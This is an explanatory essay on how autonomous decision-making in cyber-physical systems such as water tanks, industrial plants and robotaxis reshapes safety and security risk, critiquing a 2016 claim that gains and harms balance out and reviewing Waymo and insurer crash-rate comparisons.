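# How autonomous decision-making in cyber-physical systems changes safety and security threats

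## What a cyber-physical system is and when it decides for itself

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a set of networked computers, sensors and machinery that together measure and change something in the physical world. Examples include driverless cars, drones, implanted medical devices, waterworks and power grids. According to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area* (Cardenas, 2021), Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006 so that researchers in water, transport and energy could treat their common problems as one subject. Automatic control is much older than the term. Steam engines had governors from 1788 that held their speed steady without human help. In the past few decades, computers have replaced most mechanical and electrical controls, and networks have let those computers operate equipment from far away.

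NIST, the US standards institute, defines a cyber-physical system in its *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* as one that combines computation, communication, sensing and physical action to do work in which timing matters. In *Recent Cyber-Physical-System developments and their safety & security management risk factors*, Lindhout and Reniers (2025) found no definition that everyone accepts, and their own description of recent systems adds prediction, self-adjustment and learning. The NIST definition suits a question about autonomy better because it covers both a pump that follows a fixed rule and a car that steers by a learned model, so the two can be compared.

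More of these systems now act without waiting for a person. A 2016 study for the European Parliament suggested that the gains and harms may offset each other, so that the kind of risk changes but the amount does not clearly rise or fall. Assessing that suggestion requires some terms, most of which can be explained using a water tank as an example.

### The control loop

A water tank on a hill above a small town might have a floor area of 100 square metres, walls 5 metres high and a pump that can add 3 cubic metres of water a minute. Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical equipment like this operational technology (OT), as distinct from office computing. In NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the basic unit of such equipment is the control loop, which has a sensor, a controller and an actuator.

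The sensor is a gauge at the bottom of the tank that measures water pressure. The controller, a small computer, converts the pressure into an estimate of the depth, perhaps averaging several readings to smooth out ripples. It compares the estimate with a target, which engineers call the set point, and works out a command. The actuator, which is the pump's motor, carries out the command. Water flows in, the level rises, the gauge gives a new reading, and the cycle starts again. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the plant.

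The physics is one line of arithmetic. If $h$ is the depth, $A$ the floor area, and $q_{in}$ and $q_{out}$ the flows in and out, then after a short time $\Delta t$

$$h_{t+\Delta t} = h_t + \frac{(q_{in} - q_{out})\,\Delta t}{A}$$

With the pump running and the town drawing 1 cubic metre a minute, the level climbs 2 centimetres a minute. At night, when almost nobody draws water, it climbs 3.

The controller works from the estimate and has no other information about the water level. If the gauge sticks at 3 metres, the tank will overflow even if every later step in the loop works perfectly.

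### Three degrees of autonomy

In what NIST's guide calls manual mode, an operator reads the gauge and switches the pump on and off. The computer may display the level and sound an alarm, but only the operator can switch the pump. The operator's attention and speed limit how well this works, though speed hardly matters for a tank that fills at a few centimetres a minute.

The controller can instead follow a fixed rule that starts the pump when the level falls below 2 metres and stops it when the level rises above 4 metres. This is closed-loop control, because the pump changes the level, which then determines what the pump does next. A timer that ran the pump from midnight to four regardless of the level would be open-loop control. Under the fixed rule, no one approves each start and stop or needs to be awake when they happen. People still choose the two thresholds, and anyone who can read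 the rule knows in advance what the pump will do at 3.9 metres and at 4.1.

The last arrangement replaces the rule with a learned program. Engineers train it on records of past demand, weather and electricity prices, and it picks the pumping schedule that keeps the town supplied at the lowest cost, revising it as new readings come in. It might fill the tank to 4.7 metres on a night of cheap power, or let it run down before rain. People no longer set the thresholds either. They still set the objective and any outer limits, and they can still switch the system off, but they can no longer look up what the pump will do in a given situation before it arises.

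If autonomous decision-making means choosing and carrying out an action without a person approving it, the pump that follows a fixed rule is autonomous, and so was the steam governor. Replacing written rules with learned policies is newer, and it introduces its own kinds of failure. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes two that apply directly to the tank.

One problem comes from gaps in the training records. A learned program fits the situations its data cover, but where the data are thin, its output depends on the form of model the engineers happened to choose. If the records contain no burst water main, there is little basis for predicting how the program will run the pump during one. The other problem comes from how training scores mistakes. A common score is the squared difference between the predicted and true values. Under that score, a forecast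 of the water level that is 10 centimetres too low gets the same penalty at 3 metres, where the error does no harm, as at 4.95 metres, where it puts water over the wall. Engineers can change the score to penalise the more harmful error more heavily, but only if they have thought of the difference beforehand.

People have sometimes given up control because a process runs faster than they can react, not because they trust the machine. Lindhout and Reniers point to automatic safety devices that respond within milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a learned program with low confidence in its answer can hand the case to a person, but only if the process is slow enough for the person to look. There is time for that with the tank, but not when a car is approaching a pedestrian. At the scale of milliseconds, the only fallback is something like the dead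 man's switch on a train, which brings the operation to a reasonable stop.

### Accidents, attacks and risk

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by faults, mistakes or circumstances that nobody intended, while security is protection against harm that someone intends. Some languages use one word for both, but safety engineers and security engineers have mostly trained separately.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a pump that can deliver more water than the tank can hold. A threat is anything that might trigger the hazard. NIST counts hostile governments, disgruntled employees, natural disasters and human error as threats, and this broad definition is useful for discussing accidents and attacks together. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat take effect, such as a single gauge with no backup or a control panel that anyone on the internet can open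 with the factory password.

Risk combines how likely harmful events are with how much harm each would do. In the simplest version one multiplies the two for each kind of event and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the yearly probability of event $i$ and $c_i$ its cost. Suppose a minor overflow costs \$50,000 and happens once in ten years. That is a risk of \$5,000 a year. A collapse of the tank that costs \$50 million and happens once in ten thousand years also comes to \$5,000 a year. The sums are equal, but few towns would be indifferent between them, which is why it helps to speak of a risk profile as well: how the total is spread over kinds of event, from frequent small ones to rare large ones, and over the people who bear it.

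The formula also assumes that the probabilities are known. Varshney and Alemzadeh reserve the term "risk" for such cases, and use "epistemic uncertainty" when the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain. They consider a system safe only to the extent that its designers have reduced both.

Overflows have happened both by accident and by attack. On 14 December 2005, the pumps at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri kept filling a full mountaintop reservoir because the main gauges read too low. Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but they sat about a foot and a half higher than designed, and somebody had changed their programming so that both had to be wet for a full minute before they would act. The water washed away the embankment. About a billion gallons ran down the mountain, destroyed a park superintendent's house and injured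 his three children, according to ENR's *Equipment Failure Possible Cause of Missouri Dam Breach*.

A little arithmetic shows why the change to the probes mattered. Suppose each probe fails to detect high water one time in a hundred, independently of the other. If either probe can stop the pumps, the reservoir overflows only when both fail, which happens one time in ten thousand. If both must agree, it overflows when at least one fails, which happens about one time in fifty. Requiring agreement reduces false stops but makes a missed stop about two hundred times as likely.

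On 18 January 2024, a water tank overflowed in Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people. Officials learned that someone had hacked the software only when they investigated a report of the overflow, according to Government Technology's *Russian-Backed Hacking Group Linked to Texas Cyber Attack*. They shut the system down and switched to manual operation. The city manager said that the disinfection equipment was unaffected and the public was in no danger, according to The Texas Tribune's *Rural Texas towns report cyberattacks that caused one water system to overflow* (2024).

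The damage at Taum Sauk was far greater because of the volume of water and the terrain, not because one overflow was an accident and the other an attack. Whether a stuck gauge or a hacker makes the tank on the hill overflow, the same water runs into the same street. At Muleshoe, officials could not tell at first whether the overflow was an accident or an attack.

The likelihood of a stuck gauge is easier to estimate than that of an attack. A utility with thousands of gauges can count how often they stick and expect a similar rate next year. The chance of an attack depends on who wants to attack and how easy it is, and it can jump within a week if someone publishes a new tool. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's sense, it is closer to uncertainty than to risk. The calculation about the two probes also fails against an attacker, because someone who can rewrite the controller's program can disable both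 at once. Engineers multiply the chances of failure on the assumption that parts fail independently and without malice, and Cardenas stresses that attackers get past protections by exploiting exactly such assumptions.

So the remedies differ too. A second gauge, regular inspection and a high-water alarm all guard against a stuck gauge, but they do little against an intruder who can falsify every reading. Better passwords and a closed remote connection keep the intruder out, though they don't fix a stuck gauge. A few measures, often the crudest, work against both problems. For example, an overflow pipe drains surplus water into a ditch regardless of why the level rose.

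### Why a breach here differs from a data breach

When thieves copy a company's customer records, the loss is often permanent, but most of the harm comes later, through fraud or blackmail, so the company has some time to warn people and change passwords. An intruder in a control system can start causing harm at once. If the intruder blocks the stop command when the water in the tank is at 4 metres on a quiet night, the tank overflows in 33 minutes, and restoring the software from a backup does not undo the spill.

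The usual emergency measures may also do damage. Office staff can restart an infected computer and lose an afternoon of work. NIST warns that plant operators often cannot restart anything without interrupting the process, and that they must plan outages days or weeks ahead. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer rebooted after a software update meant to improve security.

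Control equipment also stays in use longer than office equipment, which lasts three to five years. NIST gives 10 to 15 years for control equipment, and a whole system can run for more than 20. A pump controller that a town installs in 2026 may still be running in the 2040s and face attacks its designers never saw. Many older controllers lack encryption, password protection or the memory to add them, and run software that the manufacturer no longer fixes. Owners can put a firewall in front of such a device to filter what reaches it, but the weakness remains until they replace the device.

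### How far autonomy had spread by late 2026

The clearest numbers are for robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was deploying driverless cars to 15 US cities in August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A few weeks later, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14, and Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. The counts probably differ because the sources use different definitions of a city and of how open a service must be to qualify. Herger also cites Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area. The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco.

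On 14 October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail one of its cars (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). By then its fleet was driving 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

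*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses more detailed figures from California's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. Between July and September 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, nearly double the figure of a year earlier, and gave 4.08 million rides. The cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9 percent of those miles, so for much of the time only people outside the car were exposed to its decisions.

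The filings also give some idea of how autonomous the cars are. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so human help grew in proportion to the miles driven. A robotaxi decides how to steer and brake from moment to moment, but the system still includes people who help when a car needs it.

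Factories and process plants are harder to count. Lindhout and Reniers, who reviewed 190 sources on industry and health care, describe robots moving from separate areas into the same workspace as people. As a result, some of the sensors and software that track where people are standing have become safety-critical. Lindhout and Reniers searched the literature in 2022, before developers began trying to use general-purpose AI models to control factory robots, so their review probably understates how much of the work machines now plan for themselves.

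Plants still rely heavily on written rules. NIST observed in 2023 that preset algorithms can often do the job and that most safety-critical operations need human oversight. Owners extend existing control systems far more often than they design new ones, so a learned scheduler like the one imagined for the tank would most likely be added to pumps and controllers already in service, some of them twenty years older than the software.

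## The claim that risk changes in kind without clearly rising or falling

The suggestion that the gains and harms of cyber-physical systems may offset each other goes back to a few texts from 2016, which differ in wording in ways that matter. The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs had a working group on civil law rules for robots, chaired by Mady Delvaux MEP. The committee asked STOA, the Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology, for evidence to inform the group, and STOA published *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* in June 2016.

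*How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes a study in three phases. First, specialists described technical trends in seven areas of use, such as health care, farming and energy, and their possible effects. Technical experts and social scientists then examined the effects together, and the team wrote scenarios of what might worry people in the years up to 2050. Finally, the team worked back from the scenarios to the laws that might need changing. The security briefing, *CPS for community security and safety* (Henshaw and van Barneveld, 2016), is on pages 64 to 74. Henshaw is a professor at Loughborough University in Britain, and van Barneveld is at the Technopolis Group in the Netherlands.

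In *Will autonomous machines make us safer?*, published on the Parliament's research blog on 18 August, Van Woensel and McCormack (2016) wrote that the good and bad effects of CPS "may balance out", in which case the world would be "neither necessarily safer nor more dangerous" for having them. They credit the briefing with the information in their post, so it is unclear whether this conclusion is also Henshaw and van Barneveld's or only their own. The study's summary concludes instead that CPS may add safety in some ways but create "a more complex world". Total risk could rise, fall or stay the same as the world becomes more complex.

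By November the wording had shifted again. In *What if I had to put my safety in the hands of a robot?*, Van Woensel and McCormack (2016) wrote that the world "should not become more unsafe" through the use of robots, but that lawmakers would have to act to keep the harms from outweighing the gains. In this version, the balance depended on legislation rather than arising on its own, and most of that legislation did not yet exist.

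Neither post adds up accidents or attacks. The study was designed to help politicians anticipate concerns, and a well-chosen list of possible effects is enough for that. It was not designed to measure whether total risk would rise or fall. The study did reach politicians, since the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, cites it in its opening lines.

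### Seven problems that come with automation

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had looked at similar technology a year earlier. For DHS's *The Future of Smart Cities* (2015), analysts interviewed 30 experts and examined transport, electricity and water systems that cities seemed likely to adopt within five to ten years. They accept that moving control from people to algorithms can protect a system from human error. They then list seven problems that the same move may bring:

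- more points of access, and so more possible routes for an attack
- loss of skill
- loss of visibility into all parts of the system
- cascading failures
- emergency plans that need rewriting because people are no longer where they used to be
- unforeseen combinations of automatic functions
- manual overrides that disappear without anyone intending it

The water tank from the previous section illustrates these risks. Each networked gauge or valve enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could enter or influence the system. Staff who never run the pump by hand get worse at it, and those who watch a screen instead of walking the site miss the damp patch at the foot of the wall. When one of several pumps fails, the others may overload and fail too, which is called a cascading failure. The emergency plan may still call for the night operator to close a valve at a station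 that has had no night operator for years. The scheduler may start filling the tank with cheap power just as separate leak-detection software shuts the outlet. The contractor who replaces the old control panel may leave out its hand switch because nobody ordered one.

The seven problems affect different parts of the risk formula. Extra access points raise the probability of an attack, and unforeseen combinations add events that nobody had listed. The other five mostly increase the harm from an event once it has begun. For example, an overflow that a practised operator with a working switch would have ended in ten minutes may run until morning. Removing human error, however, lowers the probability of ordinary mishaps. If this holds, small events become rarer and large ones become larger or more likely, so the risk profile changes even if the total risk does not.

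Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) similarly argue that AI in critical infrastructure is suited to uncertainty that statistics can represent, but performs poorly in cascading failures and crises that go beyond what its designers assumed in training. They conclude that such systems should have bounded autonomy, and that the form of human oversight should depend on the task and on how bad a failure would be. Their argument, like the DHS list, is about mechanism, and they do not estimate how often the large events occur.

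DHS analysts asked how smart technology might create or increase risks, so they were bound to find increases. They did not estimate how many human errors automation prevents, so they could not weigh the seven problems against that benefit. Their report therefore supports neither the balance claim nor the claim that the harms are larger than the gains. They also state that their scenarios are not likely futures and do not show where the risk is highest.

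### The missing premise

Written out in steps, the argument for balance runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines that act on the physical world will take over more decisions from people.
2. This will prevent some harm that occurs today.
3. It will also cause some harm that does not occur today.
4. The added harm will be about as large as the prevented harm.
5. Therefore total risk will stay about the same, while its make-up changes.

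Van Woensel and McCormack's August post has examples for the second and third steps. Its examples of reduced risk are driverless cars that never tire or lose their temper, and machines that enter disaster sites in place of rescue workers. Its examples of new risk are insulin pumps that a hacker could set to a fatal dose, and military robots that mistake civilians for opponents. Few people would dispute that autonomy reduces some risks and adds others.

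The post offers no evidence for the fourth step, which is the one that needs it. Two lists can be equally long even if the items on one matter far more. Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. A self-driving car will not crash from tiredness, but whether it crashes less overall depends on what new mistakes it makes. Van Woensel and McCormack also expect quantum cryptography, which uses physics to make codes almost unbreakable, to protect these systems from hackers. But DHS had pointed out that even strong encryption does little against someone who interferes with a car's sensors from outside.

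Other two-sided statements have the same gap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects AI in critical infrastructure to make systems more capable and improve detection of cyber threats, but also to create new threats. This supports the second and third steps but doesn't address the fourth.

Without the fourth step, the remaining claim is that the mix of harms will change and the total could rise or fall. Taken literally, "neither necessarily safer nor more dangerous" means little more than this. It would still be true if the world turned out ten times safer, because the world would not have been *necessarily* safer. The statement that the effects "may" balance out is likewise consistent with almost any outcome. Testing the claim requires a meaning that could turn out false, and there are at least three candidates.

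### Do the gains and harms cancel?

The strongest version of the claim is that the risks added and the risks removed are about equal. Comparing them requires a common unit. Counting deaths, the obvious choice, leaves out much of what the 2016 texts discuss, such as drones that collect personal data. There is no agreed way to weigh a loss of privacy against a prevented car crash.

Even for deaths alone, gains and losses would be equal only by coincidence unless something pushed them together. Extra use could do this, since a machine that makes an activity safer per mile or per hour may also lead to more miles and hours. In California, for example, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles with no passenger aboard, so each mile with a passenger took about 1.92 miles of driving. If, hypothetically, such a car crashed half as often per mile as a private car that always carries its driver, it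 would have 0.96 times as many crashes per mile with someone aboard, and nearly all of the gain would disappear. More of the gain would remain in a comparison with human-driven taxis, which also travel without passengers between fares.

Legislation might also keep the overall level of risk steady, if regulators admitted new machines only up to the level of harm that people already tolerate. In November, Van Woensel and McCormack instead asked for laws to keep the harms from exceeding the gains. Such laws would limit the harms, but they give no reason to expect the harms to reach that limit.

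To refute the claim that the changes in risk cancel out, one would have to show that total harm from some service, including rare disasters, had clearly risen or fallen while people got the same amount of service. A fall in everyday accidents doesn't by itself show that total harm has fallen.

### Or can nobody tell yet?

The claim could also mean, more modestly, that the evidence does not yet show whether the gains exceed the harms. This reading fits the phrase "a more complex world" better than the idea that gains and harms cancel out, since complexity makes risk harder to estimate whatever its size.

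martint (2018), in *Safety, security and availability concerns for advanced CPS*, a post on a blog at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, gives a reason to take this seriously. When engineers release a machine into a city instead of a fenced-off factory, the number of things they do not know about its use and its surroundings grows sharply. The post calls this a wider "cone of uncertainty" at the moment of release. Some of the harm is also of a kind that accident statistics miss. Operators can stop trains, water or electricity for a while when something goes wrong, but the longer the outage lasts, the more it costs society, even if nobody has an accident. DHS makes a related point about experience: the people who run these systems had not had much time to learn from actual events.

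*Emergent failure in infrastructure systems*, from the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the British government, distinguishes unexpected events from unanticipated ones. An unexpected event is a known possibility whose probability people underestimated, while an unanticipated event is one that nobody had recognised as possible. If the town's engineers know that the gauge can stick but think it happens once in fifty years rather than once in five, better records will correct their estimate. But there is no record to improve if nobody has thought of the scheduler and the leak detector acting together. The report also notes that surprise depends on the observer, so what surprises the town may be familiar to the manufacturer.

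This kind of ignorance can be resolved without waiting for disasters. Suppose automation saves 50 lives a year in ordinary accidents, and engineers can show that the worst possible failure would kill 200 people and happen at most once in a hundred years. The failure then adds at most 2 deaths a year on average, fewer than the 50 that automation prevents. Refuting this version of the claim therefore requires limits on both the benefit and the harm that are tight enough for the comparison to come out the same way even under the least favourable estimate. Design can help set those limits. For example, once the tank has an overflow pipe, engineers no longer need to predict every way the scheduler might fail.

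If the evidence cannot yet show which side is larger, it gives no grounds for saying that the sides are equal. The August post is easy to agree with partly because readers can confuse these two claims.

### Or does it depend on where, and for whom?

The third possibility is that no single answer would be useful. The 2016 study covered seven areas, with systems as different as crop drones and insulin pumps. Autonomy could make roads safer but power grids more fragile, and an average would then be of little use to anyone who runs either.

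Harm can also move from one group to another within a sector. According to Van Woensel and McCormack, most fatal accidents in factories with cyber-physical systems happen during maintenance, when a robot moves unexpectedly. A factory that replaces machine operators with robots may therefore protect the operators but put maintenance technicians at greater risk. Such a shift can be invisible in the total harm. If a city's traffic kills 80 passengers and 20 pedestrians a year before automation and 40 of each afterward, total deaths fall from 100 to 80 while pedestrian deaths double.

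People disagree about whether some effects are gains or losses. The August post counts drones that help governments reduce illegal immigration as a gain in security. The people trying to cross would be unlikely to agree. In November, Van Woensel and McCormack added that the same monitoring could help bring relief to refugees. Both effects may be real, and more data would not settle how to weigh them.

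The risk also depends on where a system is installed. DHS expected cities to adopt new equipment at different speeds, depending on their budgets and the size of their networks, and warned of blind spots where old equipment cannot report its own condition. Two towns could get different results from the same scheduler if one still has gauges from the 1990s.

This version of the claim would be false if risk moved in the same direction, and by a similar proportion, in every major sector and for every exposed group. Such uniformity seems unlikely, but the claim can at least be tested. It could also hold if total risk stayed the same, since large reductions in one place could offset large increases elsewhere, though people in the places with increases would still be less safe.

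### Two systems with the same average

An invented example shows why cancellation is so hard to test. An old system causes 100 accidents a year, each of which kills one person. A new system causes 50 such accidents a year and also has a 1 percent chance each year of an event that kills 5,000. The expected number of deaths, meaning the average over a very long run of years, is the same for both:

$$\text{old: } 100 \times 1 = 100 \qquad\qquad \text{new: } 50 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 5000 = 100$$

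In 99 years out of 100, however, the new system kills 50 people, so anyone who compares death counts in a typical year will conclude that it is twice as safe as the old one. In the remaining year it kills 5,050, which brings its long-run average to 100 deaths a year, the same as the old system's.

Waiting a few decades does little to reveal the risk of a rare disaster. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the chance that $n$ years pass without the disaster is $0.99^n$, which is 90 percent for ten years and 74 percent for thirty. Even honest and complete records covering thirty years would therefore probably show no disaster. It would take 299 years without one to conclude from the record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly chance was below 1 percent.

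Observing many cities at once would shorten the wait. Thirty cities that ran the system for ten years would supply 300 city-years of data, but this approach works only if a disaster in one city is independent of disasters in the others. If all thirty run the same software, a single flaw could cause disasters in all of them at once, and the data would contain much less information than 300 independent city-years.

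The result also depends heavily on the yearly chance of disaster. At 0.5 percent, the new system averages 75 deaths a year and is clearly better than the old one, but at 2 percent it averages 150 and is clearly worse. A few decades of records without a disaster are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

Two systems with the same average number of deaths can also differ in how much engineers learn from accidents and in who pays for them. A hundred separate accidents give engineers a hundred chances each year to find out what went wrong, but they can't learn from the disaster until it happens. Suppose each death costs the company responsible \$10 million and the company is worth \$20 billion. Under the old system it pays \$1 billion a year. Under the new one it pays \$500 million a year for the ordinary accidents. In a disaster it owes \$50 billion but can pay only \$20 billion before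 it goes bankrupt, which adds about \$200 million a year on average. The company therefore saves about \$300 million a year by switching, although the expected number of deaths is unchanged. The victims of the disaster, or taxpayers, bear the difference.

### Why expected harm may still be what counts

Someone could accept all this and still argue that expected harm is the right thing to compare. If a million people are equally exposed, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a given year under either system. It is hard to explain to any one of them why it should matter that, under one system, many others would die on the same day. Insisting on avoiding disasters can also lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a third system has 110 single-death accidents a year and no possibility of a disaster. A city that chooses it over the new system accepts ten more deaths a year, on average, to eliminate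 the risk of a disaster.

This argument is strong when the probabilities are known and the count of harm is complete, but the count is often incomplete. Five thousand casualties at once would overwhelm the hospitals, and patients with unrelated illnesses would die too. If there were 1,000 of these additional deaths, the new system would average 110 deaths a year instead of 100, which makes it no better than the third. Much of the intuition that a disaster is worse than its death toll may come from harms like these, which should be included in the count. The remaining disagreement is about whether a community should accept a somewhat higher average in exchange for protection from ruin. That is a question of values, and safety engineers have no special authority to settle it. martint noted in 2018 that nobody had set even a minimum for how much safer than a human driver an automated car should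 be.

The larger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. A person who cares only about expected harm needs an estimate of the 1 percent chance, and for a new kind of machine, or one that someone may attack, that estimate will be mostly judgement. It is still worth making, because half of the new system's expected deaths come from an event that most officials would never see in a working life. Halving the chance of that event would save 25 lives a year on average, as many as halving the ordinary accidents. *How will emerging technologies reshape EU internal security* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recommends that policymakers plan for worst-case scenarios before threats escalate. In the example, the average number of deaths is enough reason to do so, even without giving disasters extra weight.

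## Machine errors in place of human errors: the evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best data on whether autonomy prevents more ordinary accidents than it causes. US regulators require operators to report crashes involving their driverless cars, states record crashes involving human drivers on the same roads, and Waymo publishes how far its cars drive. These data let researchers compare crashes per mile for Waymo's cars and human drivers.

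### Making the comparison fair

A simple count of reported crashes would make robotaxis look much worse than they are, because robotaxi companies report minor incidents that human drivers often don't. Until June 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, required the companies to report almost any physical contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People rarely call the police over such a scrape. According to Waymo, people don't report about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone.

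Waymo's researchers compare only the more serious crashes, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. They take the human rate from police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leave out freeways, and raise the injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

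Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but its crash rate would seem twice as high when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo's researchers avoid this mistake by counting the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes.

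### What Waymo's figures show

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is by Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Waymo also reports 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

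Waymo paid for this research and supplied the mileage data, which is a conflict of interest. But the crash reports are public, so outsiders can repeat the crash count.

Waymo has since applied the method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its percentages imply that human drivers would have been in about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance, while its cars were in 183, or 82 percent fewer. Human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while Waymo's cars were in 3, or 95 percent fewer. If we treat the human rate as exactly known and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's counts, the intervals for these reductions are roughly 79 to 85 percent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones.

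| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

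Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but almost half of Waymo's. Waymo has fewer of them per mile than human drivers do, but their share is larger because other types of crash fell even more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (October 2026) compares the mix of crashes for every company that reports to NHTSA. It covers more operators than Waymo's study, but because it compares only shares, it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

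### Checks by insurers

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) handles unreported crashes differently. Its three authors read the written account of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of them had to agree. They judged 78 percent of the incidents too minor to report, and counted doubtful cases against the robotaxis.

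That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on non-freeway roads in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as the reduction in Waymo's own analysis.

Judging which incidents were too minor to report is subjective, and companies had noted police involvement in 16 percent of those the authors put in that category. If that share held for Waymo's driverless cars, adding the incidents that involved police would raise their rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still well below the human rate. Another weakness is that the mileage comes from Waymo, but the company would have to have overstated it threefold to account for the whole difference.

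With only 64 crashes, the results for individual crash types are much less certain. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, but the interval for that estimate includes zero difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than that of human drivers. This estimate rests on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Waymo's later finding of a large reduction in cyclist injuries.

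The two analyses agree on the overall reduction in injury crashes but use very different human rates, especially in San Francisco.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars, Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |

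Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is five times as high as the insurers'. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues average over the wider urban area. Waymo's geographic adjustment is reasonable, but the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on it.

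Even if Waymo's own count, which includes every alleged injury, is compared with the insurers' lower human rates, the reduction is 47 percent in San Francisco, 50 percent in Los Angeles, 58 percent in Phoenix and 63 percent in Austin. This comparison is deliberately unfair to Waymo because it leaves out both corrections, and the periods differ. The evidence that the robotaxis have fewer injury crashes per mile is therefore strong, but the exact size of the reduction is less certain than the published intervals suggest.

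Researchers from Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a comparison of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property damage claims were 88 percent lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92 percent lower. Claims data do not depend on what people tell the police, but they mainly capture crashes for which someone sought to hold Waymo liable. They are therefore a better measure of blame than of how often its cars are in crashes.

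These findings cannot be extended to other companies. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis until 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had ten such crashes, counting those with a safety driver aboard. Neither company published the mileage that Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate a crash rate. The favourable evidence therefore covers only the one operator that chose to publish its mileage, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so.

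### Is the average driver the right standard?

The human average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it a "way too low" bar, and Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating it does not make a car safe. Waymo replies that the average represents the driving its cars replace, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. When the Swiss Re study compared Waymo only with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, Waymo's advantage shrank by just two percentage points.

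The right comparison depends on the decision. A city considering whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the drivers they would replace, including drunk ones. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi should compare it with their own driving. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's 82 percent advantage would shrink to 64 percent. It would disappear only if careful drivers were more than five times as safe as the average.

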